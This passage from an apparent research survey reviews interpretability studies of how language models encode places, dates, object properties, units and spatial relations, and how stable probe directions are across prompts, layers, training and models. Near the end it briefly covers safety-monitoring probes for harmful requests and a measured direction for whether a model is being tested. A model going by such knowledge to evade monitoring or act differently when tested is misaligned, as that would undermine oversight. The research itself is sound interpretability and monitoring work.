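| Quantity | Task | Evidence from edits |
|---|---|---|
| Country, continent or state | Naming it, or naming a capital | Good: the answer changes to match, and other facts can often stay fixed |
| Year of birth | Stating it, or comparing two people | Fairly good, in several models, but not clearly separate from large numbers in general |
| Year of death | Comparing two people | Moderate, in one model |
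| Decade of a song, film or book | Completing a date | Three examples with one neuron |
| Elevation and population | Stating them | Answers move in the right order, but the edits may not be specific |
| Latitude and longitude | Stating them | Edits change the numbers, but not one coordinate independently of the other |
| Latitude | Comparing two cities | Almost none, in a model that can barely do the task |
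| Position of a city | Naming its country | Scores shift in the right direction, but the collapse in accuracy may be damage |
| Days, months and ages | Simple sums | Good, but close to the model's output |

The evidence is strongest for year of birth among the quantities that the model has to recall. The patches with ridge probes described earlier are consistent with this.

For place, models clearly use categories, but the evidence that they use coordinates as numerical positions is still weak. A convincing test, which none of these studies ran, would shift the model's internal location for Bangkok north in small steps. The latitude the model outputs should then rise by the intended amount while the longitude stays at about 100 degrees east, and the country it outputs should eventually change to China, then Mongolia, then Russia.

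## Object properties, amounts and positions

Most physical quantities in ordinary text don't belong to a named place or person. Some are typical properties of objects, such as the weight of an elephant, which a model has to learn in training because the word "elephant" doesn't specify it. Others are amounts given in the input, such as the weights of two parcels, one 3 kg and the other 2,500 g. For these, what matters is whether the model combines the number and the unit into a single quantity. The input may also describe a layout, such as a cup to the left of a box, from which the model may have to infer the objects' relative positions.

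### Colour, size and danger in word vectors

The early work on remembered properties compared word vectors with people's perceptions and judgements. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) used a colour space in which distances match the differences people see. Its three coordinates are lightness, position between red and green, and position between blue and yellow. The data came from 51 people who each named 330 standard colour chips.

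Abdou and colleagues fitted linear maps from the vectors of the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA to this space. They scored each map by the share of variance it explained, minus the share explained with the chips' colours shuffled. The best score was 0.78. Static embeddings and plain counts of neighbouring words scored 0.70 to 0.72, so the language models added little.

The word vectors may contribute little even to the lower scores. Abdou and colleagues represented each chip by mixing the vectors of the names people gave it. If 40 people called a chip "green" and 11 called it "blue", its vector was 40 parts "green" and 11 parts "blue". A linear map that has learned where green and blue belong can put this chip between them, even if the two word vectors are random. The test used only 18 colour words, and each vector has hundreds of numbers, so a linear map can send each word to any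 colour. Shuffling the chips' colours doesn't detect the problem, because it also destroys the link between names and colours.

Their other test avoids this because it involves no fitting. They checked whether colour words with similar vectors also name similar colours. The rank correlation was 0.33 for the best layer of RoBERTa, 0.23 for static embeddings and 0.11 to 0.17 for word counts. Text evidently reflects some of the similarities between colours, but only weakly by this measure.

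Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Projection*, also managed without a trained probe. They drew a line in the space of GloVe vectors from words for "small" to words for "large", and measured how far along it each object's vector $\vec w$ lies:

$$\text{size}(w) = \vec w \cdot \big(\overrightarrow{\text{large}} - \overrightarrow{\text{small}}\big)$$

They averaged nine such differences, using three words for each end, to make the line depend less on the choice of words. They built similar lines for danger, temperature, weight and other properties, and compared the results with ratings from 25 people for each combination of property and category, such as the size of animals.

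Across 52 combinations, the median correlation with the ratings was 0.47, or 0.61 after adjusting for how much the raters disagreed. The method recovered danger in every category where it was tested, but size only in some, including animals and mythological creatures. A few extreme cases, such as whales and mice, don't explain the result. Among the 31 combinations with clear effects, removing the ten most extreme items lowered the median correlation only from 0.62 to 0.50.

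These are unitless ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. A word vector can rank horses above dogs without encoding a weight such as 500 kg. Some properties were also too vague to test. Grand and colleagues dropped the temperature of cities because the raters hardly agreed.

### Size, mass and materials in newer models

Nobody seems to have compiled lists like Gurnee and Tegmark's for the masses, sizes or temperatures of everyday objects. There is little direct evidence that current language models encode these quantities in physical units, and most of the recent work comes from chemistry.

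*How Deep is Love in LLMs' Hearts?* (2025) trained probes on individual attention heads to classify words as big or small, including abstract words, which have no physical size. A probe that works for both concrete and abstract words probably detects what people describe as big, and would be a poor guide to length or volume.

Chemical elements are a cleaner test case because their properties are exact. *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs* (Lei and Cooper, 2025) examined how Llama models represent the first 50 elements. In the early and middle layers, probes could predict an element's group (its column in the periodic table) about as well when the model was asked for the element's atomic number as when it was asked for the group. The unrequested property became harder to recover only in later layers.

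Lei and Cooper then tested whether Llama-3.1-70B uses this arrangement. They fitted a linear map from activations to points on a spiral, on which an element with atomic number $r$ and group $g$ has the position

$$(r\cos\theta,\; r\sin\theta,\; r), \qquad \theta = \frac{2\pi g}{18}.$$

The researchers converted each element's point on the spiral back into an activation. They inserted this activation at layer 20 into a prompt that asked for the atomic number of "element" without naming one, so the model could only get the answer from the inserted activation. They repeated the test with other shapes and with shuffled values.

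| Shape | Answers within 2 of the true number | R² of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (atomic number only) | 38% | 0.89 |
| Spiral of constant width | 70% | 0.76 |
| Widening spiral | 72% | 0.82 |
| Spiral with shuffled angles | 20% | 0.64 |
| Line with shuffled atomic numbers | 10% | 0.01 |

Random guesses would be within 2 of the right answer about 10% of the time, so the model clearly uses something that the map captures. The case for a spiral is weaker. The spiral gives many more near-exact answers than the line, but the line has the higher R², so its misses are smaller. Lei and Cooper prefer the count of close answers because distances between the model's encodings of numbers are reliable only over small gaps.

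An element's atomic number is the number of protons in its nucleus, not its mass, though heavier elements generally have higher atomic numbers. It is also the element's position in a list that textbooks often repeat. The intervention would work just as well if the model stored the order of that list and nothing about the atoms.

Molecular weight is closer to a physical quantity, and *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026) trained linear probes for it on 1,000 molecules written in several text formats. But one can calculate a molecule's weight by counting the atoms in its formula, and longer formulas usually describe heavier molecules, so a probe might score well using little more than the length of the input. The probes also did best on different formats from those on which the models answered questions best, so the scores are weak evidence of what the models can use.

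*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) found that after fine-tuning on the properties of materials, some models' activations predicted a property better than their written answers did. The results varied by property. The researchers attribute the gap to the step in which a model writes its estimate as a series of tokens. This is a reason not to judge what a model encodes only by the numbers it writes, but it doesn't show that the model uses the more accurate estimate for anything.

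### Comparing amounts with units

An amount is easier to probe for when the prompt states it. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) trained linear probes to recover the numbers in addition problems from the activations of Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B. A physical amount also has a unit, and telling which of two amounts is larger requires both the number and the unit.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" Let the two amounts have numbers $r_1$ and $r_2$ and units of size $s_1$ and $s_2$. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between them is

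$$M = (\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2).$$

The left amount is larger when $M$ is positive. The first bracket compares only the numbers and the second only the units. The logarithms are to base 10, so $M = 1$ means the left amount is ten times the right one.

A model could compare two lengths by converting both to metres, or it could use a shortcut, such as picking the one with the larger unit regardless of the numbers.

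| Comparison | Numbers | Units | $M$ | Larger amount | Shortcut's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 kg or 3 g | +2.92 | +3 | +5.92 | 2,500 kg | 2,500 kg |
| 3 kg or 2,500 g | −2.92 | +3 | +0.08 | 3 kg | 3 kg |
| 2 kg or 2,500 g | −3.10 | +3 | −0.10 | 2,500 g | 2 kg |

The shortcut gets 3 kg right only by luck, since it would give the same answer for 2 kg or 1 kg. A shortcut based on the number would get 2 kg right and 3 kg wrong. Both shortcuts do well on most randomly chosen pairs but fail when the two amounts are close.

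In every model tested, for both lengths and masses, accuracy was high when one amount was much larger and fell sharply as $M$ approached zero. Comparisons between metric and imperial units tended to be harder than those within one system. The drop in accuracy alone doesn't prove that the models use a shortcut, because a model that converted units imprecisely would also make most of its mistakes on close pairs.

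To separate these explanations, Sasaki and colleagues looked for a formula that predicts how strongly a model prefers one answer over the other. They measured this preference as the difference in average log-probability between the two. The table shows the R² of several formulas for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. In a close pair, the larger length is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

| What the formula uses | All pairs | Close pairs |
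|---|---|---|
| Overall difference $M$ | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Size of the number difference and the unit difference | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

On close pairs of lengths, the true difference explains almost none of the model's preference, while two yes-or-no facts explain three-quarters of it. In a close pair with different units, the larger number always goes with the smaller unit, so both facts reduce to which side has the larger unit. Imprecise conversion would not produce such a regular preference. The results for all pairs are weaker evidence, because a preference that levels off once one length is far larger would also fit a straight line in $M$ poorly.

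Sasaki and colleagues could nevertheless decode $M$ from the activations at layer 18 of Qwen3-4B-Base, at the last token of the second amount. They decoded it much more accurately on the logarithmic scale than as a plain difference in metres. To find out which variables the model uses, they trained subspaces of the activations (sets of directions) so that patching a subspace would change the answer as changing a given variable would.

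For example, they might take the number difference from "800 m or 2 m", which is +2.6, and the unit difference from "3 cm or 5 m", which is −2. The sum is +0.6, so after the patch the model should pick the left amount in any comparison. The patch produced the predicted choice in about 88% to 96% of cases in the layers listed, against 50% for guessing. Subspaces trained to hold each length on a common scale also beat guessing, but did worse at every layer reported.

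The interventions support a narrower conclusion than the word "heuristics" in the title suggests. They show that the model compares number with number and unit with unit more than it works out each length. A model that compared this way would still never make a mistake if it added the number difference and the unit difference precisely, because their sum is exactly $M$. The evidence that the model combines the two differences crudely comes from its preferences on close pairs.

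A model that reasons in writing can avoid the problem. When comparing 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote out the conversion to 45.97 mm and answered correctly. On an easy pair, it wrote that one length was a tiny fraction of a millimetre and the other was "way larger". Sasaki and colleagues examined only examples of its output, not its activations.

A model's activations may also reveal when it is likely to rely on a shortcut. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) trained a probe to identify groups of physics questions on which a Qwen model is sensitive to a shortcut, before the model begins its answer. Given one sensitive group and one insensitive group, the probe scored the sensitive one higher 76% of the time, compared with 65% for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. Most of that advantage remained after controlling for question difficulty.

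### How one model compares two numbers

Researchers can follow a model's comparison of two numbers nearly from start to finish when the numbers have no units. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts ending in phrases such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is", and the model answered correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers.

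The activations for the numbers form a curve when plotted along their main directions of variation. Other researchers had already found similar curves for numbers, ages and temperatures. Hindupur and colleagues found that the model compares two numbers mostly by using a single straight direction for each, rather than their positions along the curve. They describe the following steps.

1. By layer 13, the activation at the first number encodes its size along one direction.
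2. An attention head in layer 14 copies this to the position of the second number, where it lies along a new direction, $v_1$.
3. The second number's size already lies along another direction there, $v_2$, almost at right angles to $v_1$. The residual stream adds the two, so a single plane now holds both sizes: $x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$. The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ describe how the encoding grows with each number.
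4. Six neurons in layer 14 respond to particular regions of the plane. Some of them compare the numbers, but only within a limited range.
5. Six neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results and respond to which number is larger over the whole range.
6. They write the result along one direction, which works as a flag for the position of the larger number.

The patches show that this flag marks which number is larger, without carrying the number itself. Suppose the model is processing 3 and 10, and the researchers replace its representation of the first number's size with the one from a run on 60 and 10. The model answers 3, whereas it would answer 60 if the patch carried the number. It treats the first number as the larger one but reads the digits from the prompt. Patching the single direction from step 1 had this effect in 94% of held-out cases with two-digit numbers, and in 80% to 86%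 with three-digit numbers.

Patching $v_1$ and $v_2$ separately worked nearly as well as patching the whole plane, which supports the claim that the model simply adds the two encodings. Moving the activation around the plane changed the answer in the expected way. When Hindupur and colleagues held the 12 neurons at their original values, patches in the plane lost much of their effect. As a control, they also held 12 random neurons.

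The patched pairs were always at least 10 apart and had different first digits, so the experiments provide less evidence about how the model tells 51 from 52. Hindupur and colleagues also note that they showed the directions are sufficient to change the answer, but not that they are necessary to produce it, so the model may have other ways of producing it. When given three numbers, the model seems to encode at each one whether it is the largest so far, but the evidence for this is weaker because patches often shifted the model's probabilities without changing its answer.

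Wurgaft and colleagues got orderly answers for days of the week and ages only when they moved activations along the curve. Hindupur and colleagues don't dispute this, and expect that tasks such as addition may depend on the curve too. So knowing the shape in which a model stores a quantity isn't enough to tell which part of that shape a given task uses.

### A quantity, or a number and a unit

None of the steps in Qwen2.5's comparison is specific to physics, and the numbers could be kilograms, euros or page numbers. Edits to elevation and population had already suggested that some models use a general encoding of large and small numbers. With such an encoding, a model could output that 60 kg is more than 10 kg without representing mass.

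If a model represents length independently of the unit, 110 cm and 1.1 m should have the same encoding at some layer. Patching the encoding of one into a prompt about the other should then change nothing, and patching in 1.3 m should have the same effect whether the source prompt gave it in metres, centimetres or inches. The common-scale subspaces in the Qwen3 study come closest to such an encoding. They did better than guessing, so the models probably encode converted lengths to some extent. But the test involved only one task, and the model got its answer more directly from the separate parts.

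The encoding should also affect answers to questions other than which amount is larger. Suppose a prompt says that a parcel weighs 3 kg and that a shelf can hold 2,500 g. A model that encodes the parcel's mass should use that encoding to predict that the shelf will break, that two such parcels weigh 6 kg, and that the parcel is harder to lift than a 2 kg one. Editing the encoded mass should change all of these answers together. This may not happen even for a plain number. In the result with 3 and 10, the size that the model compared was separate from the digits it wrote.

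When a model has to recall an object's property from training, the prompt contains no number or unit to copy, so a model that answers correctly must have learned something about the object. But the evidence on everyday objects consists mostly of rankings, which don't give absolute amounts. For example, knowing that an elephant is heavier than a horse is not enough to tell whether either can cross a bridge with a two-tonne limit.

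### Objects in a described scene

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) examined whether BART and T5 encode the states of objects as they change over the course of a text. Some of the texts were instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers, and others came from a text adventure game. Linear probes on the models' activations could often recover an object's current state, such as whether a beaker was empty. The researchers also combined activations from two texts, each of which described emptying a different beaker. The model's continuations were then more often consistent with both beakers being empty.

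In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) looked for representations of spatial position in Llama-3.2-3B. They wrote short descriptions, such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. They predicted that the model would encode these relations along three perpendicular axes, with opposites such as "above" and "below" pointing in opposite directions.

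Linear probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly, but the prompt contains the word for the relation, so the probes only had to detect that word. The geometry of the activations is more informative. In the full activations at layer 24, left and right were within about 15 degrees of being exact opposites, above and below were 63 degrees off, and in front and behind were 84 degrees off, or nearly unrelated. After the researchers reduced the activations to a few main directions of variation, all three pairs were within about 12 degrees of being exact opposites.

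They also tested whether adding the directions for "above" and "right" gives the direction for "diagonally above and to the right". In the full activations, the sum was on average 67 degrees away from the model's encoding of the diagonal. In the reduced space, it was 6 degrees away for diagonals made from above, below, left and right, and between 4 and 34 degrees in the three-dimensional version of the test. The relations are therefore arranged much like directions in space within a small subspace, but that subspace accounts for only part of what distinguishes the prompts.

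Word meanings could produce much of this arrangement. The description of a diagonal contains both "above" and "right", so even averaging static word vectors would combine the two directions in the same way. Tehenan and colleagues report no comparison with static word vectors.

To test whether the model uses the subspace, the researchers added one of the subspace's directions to the activation at the last token, just before the model answered a question about where an object was. They counted the intervention as a success if the answer contained the intended word.

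| Direction added | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

The overall success rate was 74.3%, but steering toward "behind" failed almost completely. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens, which doesn't explain the failure of "behind", a single word. If the model used a single front-to-back axis for both directions, reversing the edit for "in front" should have produced "behind".

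The high scores are also ambiguous, because an edit made just before the answer may just make the word "above" more likely. A better test would require an answer that follows from the position but needs a different word. If the edit moves the cup above the table, the model should describe the table as below the cup and predict that the cup would fall onto the table if knocked loose. If a second sentence places a lamp above the cup, the model should also describe the lamp as above the table. Tehenan and colleagues tested none of these inferences. They also left distance out of the study, so their subspace does not distinguish a cup one centimetre above the table from one a metre above it.

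## Stability across prompts, tasks, models and training

The direction for "above" in Llama-3.2-3B came from one kind of sentence, at a single layer of one version of the model. To be useful for referring to a physical quantity beyond one experiment, a direction must keep its meaning when the sentences, layer or model change. The same latitude probe should give the right answer in different prompts and tasks, at other layers, later in training and after fine-tuning. A different model's activations may have a different number of dimensions, in which case the probe can't run on them without a mapping between the two models' activations.

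Many studies change the prompt or the model, train a new probe, and find that it scores as well as the old one did. This shows that the model still encodes the quantity, but it is a weaker test of stability than reusing the old probe, whose direction may no longer predict the quantity.

A small rotation also affects a probe's estimates more than their order. Suppose a model stores latitude along one direction, and further training turns that direction by 30 degrees. The old probe then returns cos 30°, or 87%, of each latitude, so its estimate for Oslo drops from 60 degrees to 52 and its estimate for Bangkok from 14 to 12. The cities stay in the right order, so a score based on order wouldn't change. But anyone using the probe to find places at 50 degrees would get places at about 58.

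### Prompts and conversations

Gurnee and Tegmark found that their location probes scored about the same whether or not the prompt asked for a location, but they apparently fitted separate probes for each kind of prompt. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) probed for the parts of a date in several languages. It found that models arrange years along an ordered axis fairly reliably, while their encodings of months and days depend more on the language and the date format.

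A much more worrying result comes from work on truth rather than physical quantities. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and found a direction that separated true answers from false ones. They then told the model it was "opposite day". After a few exchanges, the false answers scored as more factual than the true ones along this direction.

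The direction may have tracked only the answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data. Opposite day no longer reversed the resulting direction. But when they replayed a conversation in which a model claims to be conscious, or one about the spiritual power of chakras, the scores on questions about those topics still reversed. Scores on general science questions stayed roughly the same. Steering along the direction also had very different effects at different points in a conversation.

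This suggests that the encoding of latitude stays fairly stable in most conversations, since the position of Oslo is as general a fact as the behaviour of sound. The encoding is most likely to change when the conversation is about the quantity itself, such as a long role-play set on an altered map. None of the studies of place tested this, but Bai and colleagues found that a time probe became less accurate when the model played a historical character.

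### Three spatial tasks

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, tested whether models use the same spatial encoding for different tasks. They wrote three kinds of multiple-choice question in English, Chinese and Arabic:

- In relational questions, the model combines statements about pairs of objects. One example states that D is behind C, B is left of A, C is behind B, and E is right of D, then asks where E is relative to A. Starting from A, one goes a step left to B, two steps back to D and a step right to E, so E is directly behind A.
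- In orientation questions, the model follows a list of turns and gives the final heading.
- In program questions, it starts at the point (0, 0, 0), applies moves, rotations and reflections, and gives the final position.

The model had to answer immediately with one letter. For the English questions, the table shows the R² of linear probes at the best layer and the share of correct answers. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

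| Task | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, R² | Correct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, R² | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | 0.37 | 49% | 0.38 | 4% |
| Orientation | about 0 | 28% | about 0 | 2% |
| Program | 0.40 | 62% | 0.39 | 2% |

The paper also reports about 0.25 for Qwen on program questions, which conflicts with its detailed results. Llama's scores are so far below guessing that the answer format probably caused the failure. They therefore aren't good evidence of a gap between what the model encodes and what it can do.

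An R² of 0.4 is low compared with the scores for world places, and much of it may not require spatial reasoning. Counting how often "left" and "right" occur in a relational question would already give a rough idea of the answer. An and colleagues don't report how well such a count would predict the answer.

To test whether Qwen uses the encoding, researchers changed one operation in a program, for example from "move left" to "move right", and patched activations from the changed run into the original one. The answers shifted towards the changed position, most strongly for patches in layers 14 to 18, which shows that those layers carry information that affects the answer. But the patches replaced whole activations, so they carried over any other differences between the two runs along with the position.

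An and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to spatial variables, and only 12–18% of these features were shared between tasks. That suggests the model encodes the variables separately for each task, but the figure may be too low because some of the mismatch could come from the autoencoders. An and colleagues list a separate autoencoder for each task and language, each with more than 100,000 features and at most about 420,000 tokens of training text. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn partly different features.

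### A fall before the output

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probes' scores rose until the middle layers and then fell sharply in the last ones. An and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't preserve spatial information long enough to integrate it well into its answer. The pattern is less certain for the base version, because they report its best results at layer 31 and the network has only 28 layers.

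The task provides another explanation for the fall. The correct answers are spread evenly over the letters A to D. Once the network has matched the position to an option, it needs only that option's letter, which contains no information about the position. If the last layer encoded only the letter, a probe there would have an R² of 0, even if the network had computed the letter entirely from the position.

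The patches fit this account, since they had the most effect before the fall and little effect in the last layers. Those late patches were presumably at earlier tokens, whose information the network had already moved elsewhere, because replacing the whole activation at the final token would have replaced the answer too. The low accuracy is better evidence of a real weakness than the fall is, but a network that never computed the position precisely would also make many mistakes.

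Scores for probes that predict the location of a named place don't fall in the later layers. Chen and colleagues found that probe scores levelled off around layer 12 of 24 in DeBERTa-v2, and that GPT-Neo's maps looked much the same at layer 12 and at the last layer. These probes read the activation at the place's name, where the model isn't yet choosing an answer.

Probes can score well at every layer even if the concept's direction changes between layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) therefore follows a concept's direction through the network and takes the probe from the layer where the direction stabilizes. For plain numbers in arithmetic prompts, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that probes trained at one layer also worked well at the others. Gurnee and Tegmark trained new probes for each layer, so their results can't show whether a latitude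 probe trained at one layer would work at others.

### Larger models

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, trained probes on Gurnee and Tegmark's world list for models ranging from tiny versions of BERT to Llama-2. R² rose consistently with model size across model families. Architecture and training data mattered too, since the larger BERT, with 336 million parameters, did as well as a Pythia model three times its size.

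Larger models have longer activations, which give a probe more inputs and could raise its score for that reason alone. Godey and colleagues tested this by joining each activation to a copy of itself, and the scores became slightly worse. The test is limited because a copy adds weights to the probe but no independent dimensions to the activation.

Larger models had smaller errors on every continent, but their errors were more unequal across countries, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. This inequality can grow even when errors fall in every country. If the error falls from 20 to 10 in one country and from 10 to 2 in another, the ratio between them grows from 2 to 5. Errors were smaller for countries named more often in the training text, while a place's population made no difference. A latitude probe would therefore be least reliable for places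 rarely mentioned in the training text.

Later work makes the results for the smallest models harder to interpret, because some of what they appear to encode may just be in the spelling of the names. However, spelling alone doesn't explain the whole improvement between the smallest and largest Llama-2 models. The newer studies of place tested too few model sizes to extend this trend.

### Training, fine-tuning and chat

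Following a direction through training is difficult if researchers analyse each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) separately, because they have to guess which features in different checkpoints correspond. *Learning to Read Out* avoids this by giving each feature one identity across all checkpoints and letting its direction change. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) also fits one model to several checkpoints at once, to see which features emerge, persist or disappear, but neither paper follows a physical quantity.

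The best evidence on geography comes from Park's small networks. The internal map formed in about the first 15% of training and then hardly changed, although the network's answers kept improving. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, together called Atlantis, and fine-tuned a network that had already learned all seven tasks. After fine-tuning on questions about angles, the network could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances.

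Park also trained a probe on 4,000 of the original cities and applied it to Atlantis. Its errors there were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning had included distances as when it hadn't. The probe still located the original cities accurately, so testing it only on those cities would have missed the problem. A network trained on Atlantis from the start placed it as accurately as any other city, so the position of Atlantis didn't cause the errors.

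The best measurements of probe transfer in large language models concern probes for harmful requests. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained such probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied them unchanged to two successors of each base model, a chat model and a "distilled" model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. He scored each probe by the probability that it gives a random harmful request a higher reading than a random harmless one.

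The direction between harmless and harmful requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the score changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the distilled models, rotation alone should have left the probe with 82–86% of the separation between the two groups. The probe kept 88–98%, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect it.

Tsatsos also measured 38 directions unrelated to safety, such as the length of the prompt, and they rotated by similar amounts in the distilled models. A direction for latitude would probably rotate too. The probes' readings also drifted, even though the ranking was preserved. At the same threshold, the probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of alarming but harmless requests in the base models and 38–68% in the distilled ones. A probe that predicts latitude in degrees would need recalibrating after a change like that.

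Directions seem to shift most during the first round of training after pretraining. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared versions of the Olmo models on their directions for whether the model is being tested. The base models' directions were about 44 degrees (7B) and 34 degrees (32B) from those of the later versions, which were all within 4 degrees of each other.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied statements about which country a city is in. To find where in the network the fact mattered, they took a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and patched in activations from the true statement about Paris, one layer and one token at a time. Across 238 pairs of statements, the results for Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version had a correlation of 0.99. Patches from the base model into the chat model nearly always worked,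 but patches in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that chat training keeps the old representations and adds new ones. A probe trained on the base model would still work on the old representations but might miss the new ones.

A direction can also be stable without being useful for steering. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could read the carried digits in arithmetic about equally well before and after post-training, but steering along the probes' directions didn't change the carries correctly.

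### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data, even different kinds such as text and images, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One reason they give is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. If all capable models encoded the world in the same way, researchers would not have to repeat most of this work for each one.

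Two models' activations can't be compared number by number, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each model places close together. For each of $n$ items, they found its $k$ nearest neighbours in model A and in model B, and measured the overlap:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

With $k = 2$, if Oslo's neighbours are Stockholm and Copenhagen in one model but Stockholm and Bergen in the other, Oslo contributes a half to the agreement score. In comparisons between language and vision models, the language model processed captions and the vision model processed the matching pictures. Better language models agreed more with vision models.

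Park's networks provide a cleaner test because the world underlying their data is known. Networks trained on two or three tasks had more similar activations than networks trained on one, even when they had no task in common. On a measure where 1 means identical up to rotation and scale, the similarity levelled off at about 0.85 in most of the layers examined.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that many scores of similarity between models rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common. Longer activation vectors produce more similarity by chance, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers to choose from when looking for the best match. They corrected for this by shuffling which items were matched between models and recalculating the score, including the choice of the best layers. After the correction, most of the convergence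 in overall structure disappeared. Models still agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned even the agreement on neighbours. The original test used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, so an item's ten nearest neighbours might just belong to the same broad category. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million items, the agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more cars in the set, for instance, a car's nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it may be a car of the same make. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data didn't show this fall.

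Koepke and colleagues also found that, among newer language models, better models no longer agreed more with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this to poor captions. When they used detailed captions written by people, language models with more general knowledge again agreed more with vision models (a correlation of 0.66 across 21 language models). This supports the trend but doesn't answer the objection about broad categories, because they again used 1,024 items. They also found that two language models agreed much more with each other (about 0.5) than language models did with vision models on the original captions (at most 0.14).

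Two models can agree on which places are neighbours without encoding the same coordinates. For example, both could place Lyon near Paris and Nairobi near Kampala, but arrange Europe and Africa differently. This possibility is worth taking seriously because latitude probes fail on continents missing from the probes' training data.

### Finding north in another model

Even perfect agreement wouldn't identify the direction for latitude. Suppose model B's activations are those of model A after a rotation $Q$, so that $h_B = Qh_A$. All the products between activations stay the same:

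$$(Qx)^\top(Qy) = x^\top Q^\top Q\,y = x^\top y$$

The two models then have the same neighbours and distances, but if latitude lies along a direction $w$ in model A, it lies along $Qw$ in model B. If $Q$ is a 90-degree rotation in the plane of the map, model A's latitude probe predicts longitude in model B, up to a change of sign. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis as convergence up to a transformation.

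Researchers have to learn that transformation from items they can match in both models. On a flat map, three places that don't lie on a line are enough to fix any shift, rotation or reflection. The number of items needed grows with the number of dimensions. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement between language and vision models, so a few hundred matched items might be enough if the models' representations were exact rotations of each other. Real models' representations aren't, so researchers would need more items.

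The usual method is model stitching, which learns a linear map plus a shift from one model's activations to another's. Researchers can fit the map on ordinary text, without knowing any latitudes. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used it to move probes from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to the 160-million-parameter one. The probes worked reasonably well on most datasets, but those for identifying programming languages or human languages worked only after retraining. A latitude probe could fail in the same way, because latitude accounts for only a small part of the variation in activations on ordinary text. A map can therefore get latitude wrong and still have a low average error.

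### Evidence and gaps

| Change | Best evidence | Missing test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Models encode location whether or not the prompt asks for it, but a direction for truth can reverse during a conversation | A fixed latitude probe in long conversations and fiction |
| Task | Three spatial tasks share only 12–18% of their features, by an uncertain measure | One edit to a position, checked on several tasks |
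| Layer | Number probes work across layers | The same test for places and dates |
| Model size | Location becomes easier to decode as models grow, up to Llama-2 | Recent models, with a spelling floor for each size |
| Pretraining | A map of cities settles early in small networks | A place or date direction followed through a large model's training |
| Fine-tuning and chat training | A probe for harmful requests keeps its ranking after rotations of 17 to 35 degrees | The error in degrees or years when a probe moves to a successor |
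| New places | Some fine-tuning leaves new cities off a small network's map | The same test in a large language model |
| Different model | Models agree on broad groups of neighbours, and stitching moves some probes between two small models | A translated latitude probe, tested on places not used for the translation |

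## Whether a goal could be tied to these representations

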